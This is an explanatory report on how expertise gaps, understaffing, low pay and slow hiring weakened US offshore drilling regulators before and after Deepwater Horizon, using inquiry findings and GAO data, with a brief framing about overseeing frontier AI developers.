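# Expertise gaps in the regulation of high-hazard industries: what accident inquiries found and what it means for overseeing AI developers

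## What safety regulators do and how accident inquiries judge them

A high-hazard industry, such as nuclear power, offshore drilling, commercial aviation, coal mining or oil refining, is one where a rare failure can kill many people or do damage on a very large scale. Most countries have a public body, the regulator, that sets or applies safety rules for such an industry and has the power to issue permits, inspect, give orders or impose penalties. The operator is the company that runs the hazardous plant, well, mine or system. It is responsible for running it safely, and the regulator checks that it does.

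To check a company's safety claims, a regulator has to understand the company's system, which the company nearly always knows better. An expertise gap is the difference between the technical knowledge a regulator has and what it needs to judge those claims independently. Official inquiries into several of the worst industrial accidents of the past forty years found that such gaps existed beforehand, usually alongside many other faults. How much the gaps mattered is now a practical question for AI too, because governments are beginning to oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

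### From writing rules to handling emergencies

*Functions and Processes of the Regulatory Body for Safety*, a 2018 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, divides a nuclear regulator's work into writing regulations, authorising, reviewing and assessing, inspecting, enforcing, preparing for emergencies, and communicating with the public. Regulators of wells, aircraft and mines do much the same work under other names.

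Safety regulators start with rules, which are of two broad kinds. A prescriptive rule specifies an action or equipment, such as a type of valve or a grade of steel. A goal-setting rule specifies the safety result and lets the company choose how to reach it. US offshore drilling rules before 2010 included both, according to the Chief Counsel's Report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. (President Obama set up the commission after a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people in April 2010 and sank the Deepwater Horizon rig.) One rule required the cement around the innermost steel casing to reach at least 500 feet above any layer holding oil or gas. Another required only that cement "properly control formation pressure and fluids". Anyone who knows the depths of the cement top and the oil or gas layer can enforce the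 500-foot rule, but enforcing the broader rule requires someone who can work out whether a particular cement design will hold.

The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on high-hazard industries, points out that people use "performance-based" both for rules that set a testable result and for rules that require a firm to analyse its own risks and run a system for managing them. Growing interest in the second kind, known as management-system rules, prompted the study, according to The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017). Management-system rules suit hazards that the regulator cannot list in advance, and regulators tend to combine them with specific rules. But an agency that lacks the expertise to review each firm's plan cannot really enforce them. Regulators need experts mainly to draft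 and update prescriptive rules, whereas under goal-setting rules they need experts every time a company submits something.

Next, the regulator decides whether to grant a permit (a licence or certificate in other industries), judging whether this design, at this site, will be safe enough. The IAEA guide lists checking that the submission is complete among the initial tasks. Reviewers should then understand the design and the ideas its safety rests on, and look for proof from experience or testing that anything novel works. They should not rely solely on a safety assessment by the operator or by hired consultants. The guide says the regulator should have enough full-time staff either to do the assessment or to evaluate somebody else's. The work continues after approval because operators keep making modifications, and somebody has to decide which ones matter.

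An inspector compares the running plant with the rules and the permit. Some of this is easy, such as reading dates off certificates. Noticing a hazard that no rule anticipated is harder, and a checklist doesn't help with that. A checklist can also leave out the easy checks. The US offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), inspected the Deepwater Horizon on 1 April 2010, less than three weeks before the blowout. The inspection report did not mention that certification was overdue for the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the seabed that is supposed to seal a well in an emergency. The rules called for taking the preventer apart every three to five years, but its main bodies had last been certified in December 2000. The inspectors' checklist had no line for this, and the National Commission's lawyers thought the inspectors may not have checked.

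Under the IAEA guide, a regulator's response to a violation should match its safety significance, which inspectors can't judge without knowing, for example, what a missing part was for. *Regulatory failure* (van der Heijden, 2022), a review of the academic literature, notes that heavy coercion can create animosity and make companies less willing to comply, while too much cooperation can teach them how to get away with violations.

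In most countries the regulator also has a role in emergencies. Beforehand, it checks that the operator has made emergency arrangements and that they fit with those of outside responders. During an emergency, it has to quickly interpret partial readings, most of which will come from the operator.

### A complete form and a safe design

On 16 April 2010, four days before the blowout, BP asked MMS to approve a change in how it would temporarily close the Macondo well. The rules required the top of the final cement plug to be no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed. BP wanted a plug 3,000 feet down. It argued in 40 words that the greater depth would lower the chance of damaging the seat of a lockdown sleeve (a device that locks the casing in place at the wellhead), that the closure was only temporary, and that a longer plug would compensate for the depth.

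BP's application was adequate as a form, since it gave the depths, the volume of cement and a reason. The legal test was much harder to meet, because an alternative procedure had to be at least as safe as the existing requirement. To judge that, a reviewer would have had to ask what else would hold back the oil and gas if the cement at the bottom of the well failed. BP was relying on a single barrier inside the well. The reviewer would also have had to ask whether replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater would leave too little weight in the well to balance the pressure below, whether BP could set the plug before removing the mud, and whether another arrangement could accommodate the sleeve.

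MMS approved the request in under 90 minutes. The official who handled it told the National Commission's investigators that he had spoken to BP and thought it would help to set the sleeve at that stage. He admitted that he had no training or expertise in lockdown sleeve procedures.

MMS did not check the paperwork very well either. Three BP applications from 14 and 15 April contained obvious errors. One described the same casing as 7 inches wide on one page and 9 inches on another. All three gave a cement volume equal to 26 barrels, well short of what the 500-foot rule required, when BP planned to pump 60. MMS approved all three applications. The errors were harmless, but they suggest that nobody read the forms closely or examined the design behind them.

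### Four conditions that people run together

Lack of expertise was only one of MMS's problems. A regulator can have too few staff, staff without the right skills, staff who lack information, or staff who know of a problem but do not act. The Macondo record has examples of all four. They are hard to tell apart from outside because each ends in an approval that should not have been given, but they need different remedies.

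Staffing in the New Orleans district office had not kept pace with its workload. The office had one designated drilling engineer for permits, who reviewed several hundred a year. *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (Lewis, Kendall and Suh, 2010), from the Interior Department's own safety board, found that applications to modify permits in the district rose from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009, or more than eight for every working day. Even an excellent engineer skims applications under that load. Still, the National Commission's lawyers doubted that more staff alone would have helped, and wrote that putting more inspectors on the rig would not have prevented the blowout.

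More time does not make up for a shortage of skills. Given a week to review the deep plug, the official who approved it might still not have known which questions to ask. Lewis and colleagues also found that offshore inspectors started and continued in their jobs with no standardised training, testing or certification, so the agency had no common measure of what they could do. To find such gaps in skills, the IAEA offers nuclear regulators a method that compares the competences they need with those they have.

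Capable staff sometimes lack the information they need. BP's applications gave the planned height of the cement but not the height of the uppermost layer containing oil or gas, so a reviewer could not properly check the 500-foot rule, the one cementing requirement MMS staff said they routinely enforced. In the New Orleans office, engineers on call at night took 15 to 20 calls a week and could not open the permit database from home. Regulators can also fail to use the information they receive. BP had to submit charts of the underground pressures it expected, but MMS staff did not review the data in them.

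Some regulatory staff see a danger but don't raise it. Several MMS staff recognised risks in features of the Macondo design, or advantages in features that BP had left out, but none suggested a change. They told the National Commission's investigators that their role was to check compliance with specific requirements, not to give design advice. One feared that he might be held responsible if his advice caused problems. More training would have done little for these staff, who needed a mandate to object and managers who would back them when they did.

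These conditions contribute to one another. A good engineer would have noticed that the form left out the depth of the oil and asked for it, so the regulator lacked that information partly because it lacked skill. An overloaded office has no time to train anyone. A fair test for a failure is to ask what would have changed the decision: more staff, a specialist, a document, or the authority to refuse. For the deep plug, the best answer seems to be a specialist with more than 90 minutes and the authority to refuse.

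### Delegation and capture

Regulators that are short of experts often rely on the industry's. Delegation means authorising a company's own employees to carry out checks on the regulator's behalf, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it certifies aircraft. This assigns the checks to the best-informed people, but the regulator still needs enough knowledge to tell when those people are wrong or when their employer is pressuring them.

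Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. It can happen without bribery, because officials who deal with the same few companies for years may come to see problems as the companies do. Yet officials need some closeness to the companies to learn the technology. Lodge and Hood's *The Risk of Risk Regulation* treats this as the standing dilemma of regulating high-hazard industries, since both "togetherness" and social distance between regulator and company have benefits and drawbacks.

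It is hard to tell from the outside whether a reviewer approved a request because industry had captured the agency or because the reviewer did not understand the request. *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (Black, 2014) describes how the US Minerals Management Service (MMS) collected royalties from the wells whose safety it oversaw and linked officials' pay to how quickly they issued licences. Engineers told Lewis and colleagues that some operators called one district office after another until they found someone who would approve a request. These accounts may point to capture, but the National Commission's lawyers, who knew of earlier ethics scandals at the agency, found no evidence that ethical lapses played any role in the Deepwater Horizon blowout. An agency can have bad incentives and also lack expertise, and the evidence does not always show which led to a particular approval.

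### The kinds of inquiry and their powers

An inquiry here means any official investigation after an accident. Inquiries differ in who appoints them and whom they can force to answer questions, and this affects what they find. The Deepwater Horizon accident led to several inquiries at once, so it is useful for comparing them.

A presidential commission has prestige and a wide brief, but not necessarily the power to compel evidence. President Obama created the oil spill commission by executive order, which did not give it subpoena power. A bill in Congress, H.R. 5481, would have let it compel witnesses to testify and companies to produce records. The House passed the bill by 420 votes to 1, according to a letter on the website of the Office of Senator Markey, but Republicans blocked it in the Senate. A fourth attempt failed that autumn, a day after the commission's co-chairs said that the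 lack of subpoena power was hurting their work, according to an article posted by the Office of Senator Shaheen. Congress had given subpoena power to earlier commissions. The Office of Senator Gillibrand cited the Warren Commission, on the assassination of President Kennedy, and the commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

This gap allowed Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well, to withhold documents that would have shown more of its operations there. According to the Markey letter, the federal government cooperated fully. The commission therefore probably learned more about the regulator, MMS, than about some of the companies, which matters when reading its report's harsh criticism of the agency. Such commissions are good at connecting an accident to years of budgets, mandates and politics.

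Agencies can also investigate under their own statutes. The Coast Guard and the Interior Department ran a joint investigation under an order that the House Natural Resources Committee later published. The investigation had the powers of both agencies, including legal powers that the commission lacked, and it used the public hearing procedures of a formal Coast Guard board. But MMS, the Interior agency whose approvals were in question, was one of the investigators.

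A parliamentary commission answers to the legislature, which helps when the government is under suspicion. Japan's parliament passed a special law to create one after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. Its ten members came from outside parliament, held public hearings, and could ask parliament to use its investigative powers to obtain documents. Such a commission is well placed to examine relations between ministries, regulators and a powerful company.

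Judges have led other inquiries, including those into the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 and the Pike River mine explosion of 2010. A judicial inquiry can typically summon witnesses and question them under oath, with lawyers for the different parties testing the answers. It is slow and expensive, but it is probably the best way to establish who knew what, and when. Investigators need that evidence to distinguish officials who did not understand a danger from those who understood it and allowed it to continue.

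An inspector general is a watchdog inside a government department. In the United States, inspectors general have access to their department's records and can subpoena documents from outsiders, though most cannot compel outsiders to testify. They are good at examining workload, training and reporting lines. After Deepwater Horizon, the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* drew on more than 140 staff interviews, two surveys and over 2,000 documents. The safety board's report, by Lewis and colleagues, used the same fieldwork, so neither report independently confirms the other. Much of the evidence was employees' testimony about their own agency, which is less reliable than the permit counts. The employees were in the best position to know, but they had some reason to blame overwork rather than their own mistakes.

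A technical panel of engineers and scientists usually has no power to compel anyone to cooperate, and works from physical evidence and whatever the parties hand over. It can explain how equipment failed. Forensic engineers working for the joint investigation found that the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer had failed to seal because drill pipe had buckled and jammed between its cutting blades, which testimony could not have revealed. A panel can also describe good oversight. The National Academy of Engineering and the National Research Council recommended combining strong safety goals with mandatory oversight at critical points during drilling, according to *Industry, regulators should take 'system safety' approach to offshore drilling* (2011). Such panels are less able to explain why a regulator had too few engineers.

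All of these bodies reason backwards from a disaster, with hindsight. Van der Heijden warns that "regulatory failure" is often partly an observation that something went wrong and partly a rhetorical claim that regulation was the reason. The official reports also seldom single out expertise as a cause. Black drew six contributory causes from the inquiries into five disasters, including Macondo and Pike River. Among them are incentives, organisational dynamics, poor communication and weak accountability. The closest to an expertise gap is "misunderstandings of the problem and the potential solutions", which could cover an agency that lacked a specialist or a well-staffed one with the wrong theory.

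## How low pay and slow hiring cost a regulator its engineers

An engineer who can judge the design of a deepwater well can usually earn more working for an oil company than for a government. This pay gap between regulators and industry can indirectly lead to missed inspections. Some good applicants never join the regulator, and some of its engineers leave. Replacements take months to hire and longer to train, and the office inspects less in the meantime. The best measurements of these effects come from the US Interior Department's oil and gas bureaus, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, has studied repeatedly.

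The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) oversees drilling on land. Two other bureaus took over offshore work from MMS in 2011. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) reviews drilling permits and carries out inspections.

For *Oil and Gas* (2014), GAO sent a survey in January 2013 to the managers of all 44 field offices with oil and gas duties, and 40 replied. It asked about vacancies in six occupations during 2012, why it was hard to hire and keep people, and how the vacancies affected the work. GAO also analysed federal data on departures and pay, the bureaus' hiring dates, and offshore inspection records. It warned that the survey recorded managers' perceptions and could not isolate cause and effect, so the personnel records are the stronger evidence.

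### Pay and departures

Pay data for 2002 to 2012 showed a wide and growing gap between industry and federal salaries for petroleum engineers and geologists. The comparison excluded benefits and other compensation. GAO found no significant gap for natural resource specialists, a group that includes biologists, and BLM officials said industry had no equivalent job.

The pay gap was wider where companies were drilling most. At one BLM office in North Dakota, applications to drill rose from 84 in fiscal year 2007 to 287 in 2012, during a shale oil boom. Officials there said that industry's starting salaries for engineers were at least twice what BLM paid mid-career engineers, and that applicants for inspector jobs could earn 60 to 70% more in industry. These figures are recruiters' accounts, not survey data, but they are consistent with the replies from other offices. All 24 offices that answered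 the question said that salaries hindered them in hiring petroleum engineers, and 22 said "greatly".

In fiscal year 2012, 21.7% of BLM's petroleum engineers left their posts, compared with 9.1% of staff across the federal government. From 2010 to 2012, the engineers' annual attrition rate, which counts departures for any reason, averaged 21.2% at the five BLM offices with the most drilling applications and 11.4% at the others. Competition from industry would produce this difference, but heavy workloads at the busier offices may also have driven people out.

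Other figures in the same study suggest that pay mattered less. BLM averaged only 69 petroleum engineers that year, so the 21.7% who left were about 15 people. Slightly fewer than half of them resigned, and the rest retired, transferred or left for other reasons. Only one other group, BSEE's inspectors, exceeded the federal average, at 10.1%. Offshore petroleum engineers, geologists and geophysicists left less often than the average federal employee, although oil companies wanted them too. Many people evidently accept lower pay in exchange for other benefits. For example, BSEE staff rarely spend more than two to five nights offshore, while many industry jobs require two weeks at a time.

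Low attrition does not prove that an oil and gas regulator has the skills it needs to assess difficult wells, because attrition figures leave out people who never joined. GAO reported in 2012 that the petroleum industry typically hired the top applicants, leaving Interior with less-skilled ones.

### Months to fill a post

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, wants agencies to fill a post within 80 days of a manager identifying the need. In fiscal year 2012, BLM took an average of 126 days to hire a petroleum engineer and 149 days to hire an inspector. The offshore bureaus were slower, averaging 197 days for petroleum engineers and 182 for inspectors who started work between October 2012 and March 2013. Nine of the 23 petroleum engineers hired in that period took more than six months to hire.

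To fill a post, managers had to write a job description, advertise the post, list the qualified candidates, interview them, and run background and security checks. Officials told GAO that they often took weeks or months to contact applicants, who by then had found other work. Slow hiring makes low pay a bigger obstacle to recruitment, since the applicants with the most offers are the least likely to wait.

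Some of the delay was avoidable. BSEE gave managers 90 days to choose among eligible applicants until August 2012, when it cut the limit to 30, still twice the 15 days in OPM's model. The bureaus could not easily tell what caused the rest of the delay because their records were poor. Some of Interior's data listed people as hired in zero days or one day. According to Interior officials, the department cut its average hiring time from 190 days in 2009 to 80 in 2012, so hiring for the oil and gas posts was lagging behind the rest of the department.

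### What these rates do to a small office

Attrition and hiring time together give a rough vacancy rate. Suppose that BLM loses petroleum engineers at 21.7% a year, evenly through the year, and that a replacement starts 126 days after each departure. The number of empty posts for each engineer at work is then

0.217 × 126/365 ≈ 0.075

or about 7.5 empty posts for every 100 engineers, which is 7% of all posts. With the federal average attrition and the 80-day target, there would be only 2 for every 100. Meeting the hiring target alone would bring BLM's figure down to 4.8, while bringing attrition down to the federal average would cut it to 3.1. On these numbers, keeping engineers helps more than hiring them faster.

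Many field offices had only one or two people in a given job, so even an average vacancy rate of 7% could leave them short-staffed. If each of two engineers has a 21.7% chance of leaving within the year, independently of the other, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.783², or 39%. The office then has half its engineers for about four months. The chance that both leave is about 5%, and higher if both are drawn to jobs in the same boom or if one departure overloads the remaining engineer.

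The loss of experience may matter more than the vacancies. At a constant attrition rate of 21.7%, engineers stay an average of 1/0.217, or about 4.6 years, compared with 11 years at the federal average rate. Roughly one engineer in five would be in the first year of the job, nearly three times the share of posts that were vacant. BLM officials later said it took 12 to 18 months to recruit, train and certify an entry-level engineer or inspector. New staff work more slowly, and experienced colleagues must spend time teaching them.

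The calculation wrongly assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. More than half of BLM's petroleum engineers would be eligible to retire by 2017, so the bureau had many veterans alongside its newcomers. *Statement of Ned Farquhar* (Farquhar, 2014), an Interior official's testimony to a House committee, describes a similar split offshore. About 84% of BOEM's engineers had either at most ten years' experience or more than thirty. Once the veterans retire, such an office has few mid-career engineers to replace them.

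It also assumes that BLM replaced everyone who left, but the bureau's average number of petroleum engineers fell from 79 in fiscal year 2010 to 69 in 2012. GAO accordingly recorded more vacancies than turnover alone would produce. Across the three bureaus, 36 field offices with 177 petroleum engineer posts advertised 66 vacancies in 2012. If each advertisement was for one post that stood empty for 126 to 197 days, 13 to 20% of the posts were empty on an average day. That estimate is too high if some posts were advertised more than once.

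A regulator that has to expand quickly after a disaster can be badly short of staff even if few people leave. BSEE's inspector attrition of 10.1% and its 182-day hiring time imply that about 5% of its offshore inspector posts in the Gulf of Mexico should have been empty. In October 2012, 58 of 129 were, or 45%. Most of these were new posts. Congress had funded an increase from 52 inspectors to 129 after Deepwater Horizon, and BSEE had filled only about a quarter of the additional posts.

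### From empty posts to missed inspections

US law requires an inspection of every offshore facility at least once a year. GAO modeled how many inspections BSEE could carry out at the 2,498 oil and gas production facilities in the Gulf. It used records of 1,239 inspections to estimate how long an inspection took at each type of facility. Inspecting a large, high-risk facility took about 22.4 staff hours, including travel and paperwork, and inspecting a small, low-risk one took about 4. The average production inspector spent 627 hours a year on these inspections. GAO then simulated a year of inspections 1,000 times at each of three staffing levels, varying the inspection times and the inspectors' hours. In each run, the inspectors visited every facility once, if they could, and used any remaining time for second visits to the 1,409 facilities that BSEE classed as high-risk.

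| Production inspectors | Total inspections in the year | Second visits to high-risk facilities |
|---|---|---|
| 34 (about the 2010 level) | 1,813 (1,575 to 2,061) | 0 |
| 48 (about the 2012 level) | 2,531 (2,263 to 2,788) | 74 (0 to 290) |
| 62 (if BSEE had added twice as many) | 3,066 (2,785 to 3,386) | 568 (287 to 888) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. At its 2010 staffing level, BSEE would have missed more than a quarter of the required annual inspections. Adding 14 inspectors brought it roughly up to the legal minimum but left little time for extra visits to the places it considered most dangerous. Another 14 would have let it visit about 40% of those places a second time.

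GAO's estimate of how many inspections 48 inspectors could do came within 1% of the 2,511 that BSEE did in 2012. But GAO had built the model from the same year's data, so the close match is limited evidence of its accuracy. Facility size and risk explained only 37% of the variation in inspection times, and BSEE objected that the analysis was limited. GAO accepted that the model could not make precise predictions but stood by the broad result. The model also estimates how many inspections BSEE can do, not how many facilities it would reach. In 2012 BSEE did slightly more inspections than there were facilities, but it visited some facilities more than once and others not at all.

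In the survey, 13 of 20 BLM and BSEE offices with inspector vacancies said that they had done fewer inspections as a result, and 9 said that their inspections had been less thorough. Vacancies for petroleum engineers led 8 of 21 offices to review fewer drilling applications. Some offices borrowed staff from other offices. The North Dakota office, for example, brought in staff from Montana and made progress on its backlog, but work in the Montana office suffered.

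None of this evidence links missed inspections to accidents. GAO counted visits, but an extra visit helps only if the inspector can recognise what is wrong.

### Testing the pay remedy

In February 2011 the Interior Department asked the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) for a special salary rate, a higher federal pay scale for hard-to-fill jobs. OPM declined at first because of a government-wide pay freeze. Congress then granted petroleum engineers, geologists and geophysicists in the Gulf region, but not inspectors, 25% above base pay. The increase took effect in April 2012, 14 months after the request.

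Few people gained anything like 25%. Most federal employees already receive a locality supplement on top of base pay, and the supplement is larger in expensive labour markets. Under the rule in BOEM's *Special Salary Rates for Key Positions*, the bureau paid either the special rate or base pay plus the locality supplement, whichever was higher. An engineer with base pay of $60,000 would have a special rate of $75,000. If a 15% locality supplement had already raised the engineer's pay to $69,000, the special rate would add about 9%. If a 28% supplement had raised it to $76,800, the engineer would gain nothing. Staff at BSEE's office in Lake Jackson, Texas, gained nothing because their locality supplement exceeded 25%.

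Interior could also pay recruitment, relocation and retention awards of up to 25% of basic pay, but at first it rarely did. From 2010 to 2012 the offshore bureaus gave no retention awards to petroleum engineers, and BLM gave four. In 2011 the department spent about $1 million less on such awards than the rules allowed. BLM officials blamed tight budgets, and one said some managers were unsure what the rules permitted.

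Farquhar's testimony gave the department's case for the special rate. BSEE had used it to hire 46 people and had lost only three who qualified for it. At BOEM's Gulf office, 46 of 124 specialists could have retired, but only four had done so since the rate began. Farquhar said that most of those eligible had stayed because of the higher pay, but offered no survey or comparison to support this. But Farquhar also reported that in fiscal year 2013 six petroleum engineers and two inspectors turned down jobs in the Gulf to work in industry, and one student refused a $35,000 retention incentive. BOEM still had 25 vacancies, including 10 that higher pay could not fill because they had no funding, which Farquhar attributed to automatic budget cuts.

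Interior was paying key staff much more by the time GAO returned to the subject. In fiscal years 2015 and 2016, OPM approved rates up to 35% above basic pay for key staff in 11 states. The number of BLM and BSEE employees receiving retention payments rose from 14 in 2012 to 346 in 2014. GAO's *Oil and Gas Oversight* (2016) found that Interior had not evaluated whether the higher rates and retention payments worked. Hiring still sometimes took as long as 190 days. The new rates also caused tension between bureaus. BLM had requested the 35% for its natural resource specialists, but BOEM managers had not requested it for their biologists because they didn't know they could.

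Officials believed the payments had helped, and those at BLM called them "somewhat effective" in May 2015, according to GAO. But the price of oil had fallen from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to about half that by early 2015, and it went below $30 in early 2016. Companies that had been outbidding the government were hiring less. Officials named the downturn as a likely reason vacancies were easier to fill, and BLM expected private hiring to recover.

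To show what an evaluation might look like, GAO modelled departures among about 29,000 federal employees hired into these occupations from 2003 to 2014, at Interior and elsewhere. Each additional $1,000 of pay was associated with roughly 2% lower odds of leaving. At that rate, a $20,000 rise would cut the odds by about a third, a substantial reduction that would still not stop the losses. People also left more often when energy share prices were rising. In the model, a 30-point drop in the annual growth of an energy share index had about the same effect as a $5,000 pay rise. The model probably understates how much an oil slump matters to petroleum engineers, because it also covered many biologists and other staff whom oil companies rarely hire.

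These results are associations, and because employees who take a retention payment must also agree to stay for a set period, the model cannot separate the effect of the payment from the effect of the agreement. Two results also suggest that pay is only part of the explanation. First, natural resource specialists and environmental protection specialists were more likely to leave than general inspectors, although industry pay did not strongly attract the natural resource specialists. Some of them had moved to other federal agencies where they could use more of their training. Second, after allowing for pay, the odds of leaving were about three times as high for BSEE staff as for people in the same occupations outside Interior.

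Interior eventually gave GAO an evaluation in November 2019, a summary of staffing data for fiscal years 2016 to 2018 that showed a net gain in key oil and gas staff across the three bureaus. Officials credited the special rates, and GAO marked its recommendation as implemented. The evidence is weak because a before-and-after count that begins during an industry slump cannot show what would have happened without the higher pay.

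Interior could have run a better test of whether special pay rates reduced departures. The 2012 increase benefited engineers elsewhere in the Gulf but not those at Lake Jackson, and BLM's natural resource specialists later received a special rate that BOEM's biologists did not. Comparing departures in these groups over the same years would have removed much of the oil market's influence, although the numbers at Lake Jackson would have been small. The special rates probably helped keep some engineers, but nobody has measured how many.

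### Staffing in 2025 and 2026

GAO keeps a High-Risk List of federal activities especially vulnerable to waste, fraud and mismanagement. It added Interior's oil and gas management in 2011, partly because of the staffing problems. Federal News Network's *‘How you do it matters’* (2025) reported that skills gaps across the federal workforce have been on the list since 2001. Both were still on the list in June 2026, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the Interior Secretary.

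Workforce planning has also been weak. BLM's 2019 announcement that it would move its headquarters to Colorado led many staff to leave, and headquarters vacancies rose by about 169%, according to GAO's *Federal Oil and Gas* (2025). GAO told the department that BLM still had no agency-wide workforce plan in May 2025.

Government policy, rather than competition from industry, is the main cause of recent staff losses at the offshore regulators. *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reported that BOEM and BSEE had shrunk from 1,500 full-time staff under the Biden administration to about 1,000, and that the Trump administration proposed cutting that to 874. These figures cover all employees, so they do not show how many engineers left. But hundreds of people took buyouts or early retirement, and early retirement is designed for long-serving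 staff.

In July 2026 Interior merged the two bureaus into a single Marine Minerals Administration. Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration* says the official aims were better safety, efficiency and coordination, and that the new director must report within a year on steps to expand and modernise the inspection programme. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that critics said the merger reversed a key reform made after Deepwater Horizon.

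Walter Cruickshank, a former acting director of BOEM, told Northey and Stevenson that the agency could move people from offshore wind to oil and gas, and might have enough staff unless companies showed strong interest in the new leases. But in a public comment in autumn 2025, the top offshore safety regulator in Alaska wrote that cuts had left the Alaska office "below sustainable levels" for the existing amount of leasing, at a time when Congress had ordered more lease sales. After the comment made the news, the administration put the official on leave.

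## Technology outgrows the inspectors: offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 to manage oil, gas and minerals under federal waters. It leased seabed to companies, collected the rents and royalties, approved drilling permits, and inspected rigs and platforms.

The blowout at BP's Macondo well on 20 April 2010 killed 11 people and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil over the next three months, the largest offshore spill in US history. According to Lewis and colleagues, the accident challenged 40 years of belief that companies could operate safely offshore under the existing rules and oversight. By then the industry had moved into much deeper water, but the inspection force had barely grown.

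### Nine times as many deepwater wells

The Gulf of Mexico had 65 producing wells in water more than 1,000 feet deep in 1985 and 602 by 2009. MMS had 55 inspectors in 1985 and 58 about twenty years later, so the number of deepwater wells per inspector rose from about one to about ten.

These figures suggest that the work had become harder, though they are a poor measure of workload because most Gulf platforms stood in shallow water and one deepwater platform can serve many wells. On a fixed platform in shallow water, the blowout preventer usually sits at the surface, where an inspector can look at it. The Deepwater Horizon's was on the seabed, under 5,000 feet of water, so inspectors had to rely on test records. The oil lay another 13,000 feet down, at very high pressure. Drilling mud must be heavy enough to hold back oil and gas but not so heavy that it cracks the rock, and in deep water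 the range between those weights is often narrow. Inspectors did not learn to judge such a well from years of experience on shallow-water platforms.

The agency was also short of money. Its budget reached its low point in 1996, just as deepwater development was expanding, according to chapter 3 of *Deep Water*, the National Commission's full report of January 2011.

MMS also spread its inspectors unevenly. Around 2010 it had about 60 for nearly 4,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 67, and 10 for 23 facilities off the Pacific coast, or one for roughly every two. Official counts vary, but all show a large gap. The ratios overstate the difference in workload, since many Gulf facilities are small. Based on GAO's later estimates of inspection times, one inspector could visit all 23 Pacific facilities once a year, while doing the same in the Gulf would take between 26 inspectors, if all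 the facilities were small and low-risk, and 143, if all were large and high-risk.

The Pacific office had plenty of inspectors but still lacked some of the expertise it needed. The Interior Department's Office of Inspector General found that eight of the office's ten permit staff, with more than 200 years of combined experience, would soon be able to retire. Staff said they had no time to complete their own studies of the oil fields, so they relied on the operators' interpretations.

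Some of the pressure on the Gulf offices had little to do with new technology. The surge in applications to modify wells in the New Orleans district began with Hurricane Ivan in 2004 and grew after Katrina and Rita in 2005. Plugging an intact well cost about $100,000, whereas repairing and plugging a damaged one cost $10 million to $15 million. One employee thought companies were plugging vulnerable wells before the next storm. By 2010 the district was receiving ten more applications a week than it could process. The engineer who specialised in them had a backlog of about 400 and could not take time off for training. Routine work on existing wells was taking up time an engineer might have spent learning about new ones. The Inspector General's staff found no evidence that the workload had led to improper approvals, but thought it made mistakes more likely.

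### What inspectors learned and checked

MMS inspectors learned mainly on the job, from colleagues who had learned the same way. *Deep Water* reports that almost half of those who answered the safety board's survey thought they had not received enough training, and some said they relied on company representatives to explain the technology at a facility. Only 126 of the 199 staff who received the survey replied. Even so, an inspector who needs the company to explain its equipment will find it hard to notice when the explanation is wrong.

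On a visit, inspectors worked through a list of possible violations, known as potential incidents of noncompliance. They checked, for example, that safety valves closed and that the crew had tested the blowout preventer on schedule. Such checks catch neglected equipment but cannot reveal an unsound well plan. The Marine Board, an advisory body of the National Research Council, had warned MMS of this limitation in 1990. It thought that inspecting against a list encouraged companies to equate compliance with safety, and it advised inspectors to pay more attention to human error, operating procedures and changes to equipment.

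MMS tried to act on the advice. In 1991 it proposed requiring every operator to run a safety management system. Companies objected, and their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, published a voluntary standard in 1993. MMS accepted the voluntary approach and still had no binding rule in April 2010. It issued one that October. The agency had understood this weakness for nearly twenty years, so the delay suggests a lack of authority or resolve more than a lack of knowledge.

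### Decisions the rules left to BP

When technology changes faster than the rules, companies ask for more exceptions. MMS engineers could grant a "departure", which let a company do something other than what the rules required. The Interior Department's Office of Inspector General found that 675 (20%) of the 3,370 drilling permits approved by the Gulf office from 2005 onwards included at least one departure. The Gulf office approved 2,414 departures in all. Interviews suggested that engineers might be granting departures without proper justification, and the investigators were particularly concerned about deepwater wells.

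Departing from a rule may well be safer than following it, especially if the rule was written for a different kind of well. But someone has to judge whether each departure is safe. A regulator with outdated rules therefore needs more expertise than one with current rules, even if the number of wells stays the same.

No rule required BP to act differently on several important points at Macondo. BP used six centralisers, devices that hold the steel casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it, although Halliburton's computer modelling had indicated that 21 were needed. BP also decided not to run a cement evaluation log, a set of measurements that can show gaps in the cement. The rules required further checks only if there were signs of a problem. BP saw none and sent the logging crew home on the morning of the blowout.

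BP also had to decide how to test whether the well was sealed. In a negative pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure of the oil and gas outside. If the cement is sound, nothing flows in and the pressure stays low. No MMS rule required this test or specified how to run it or what counted as a pass. On 20 April the crew bled the drill pipe pressure down to zero more than once, and each time it climbed again, eventually to 1,400 pounds per square inch, which was a sign that oil and gas were getting in. The crew and BP's supervisors accepted a mistaken explanation for the pressure, saw no flow from a second pipe, and decided that the well had passed. They went on replacing heavy mud with seawater, and the well blew out less than two hours later.

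A regulator that understood deepwater wells could have required the test and set a clear pass mark. Any inspector could then have enforced the rule, and the crew would have had less room to explain away a bad result. On this evidence, MMS may have needed experts more for writing its rules than for visiting rigs.

One existing rule required a company to show that the blades of its blowout preventer could cut the drill pipe at the highest pressure it expected. BP's permit application did not include this information, and the MMS engineer who approved the application testified to not asking for it.

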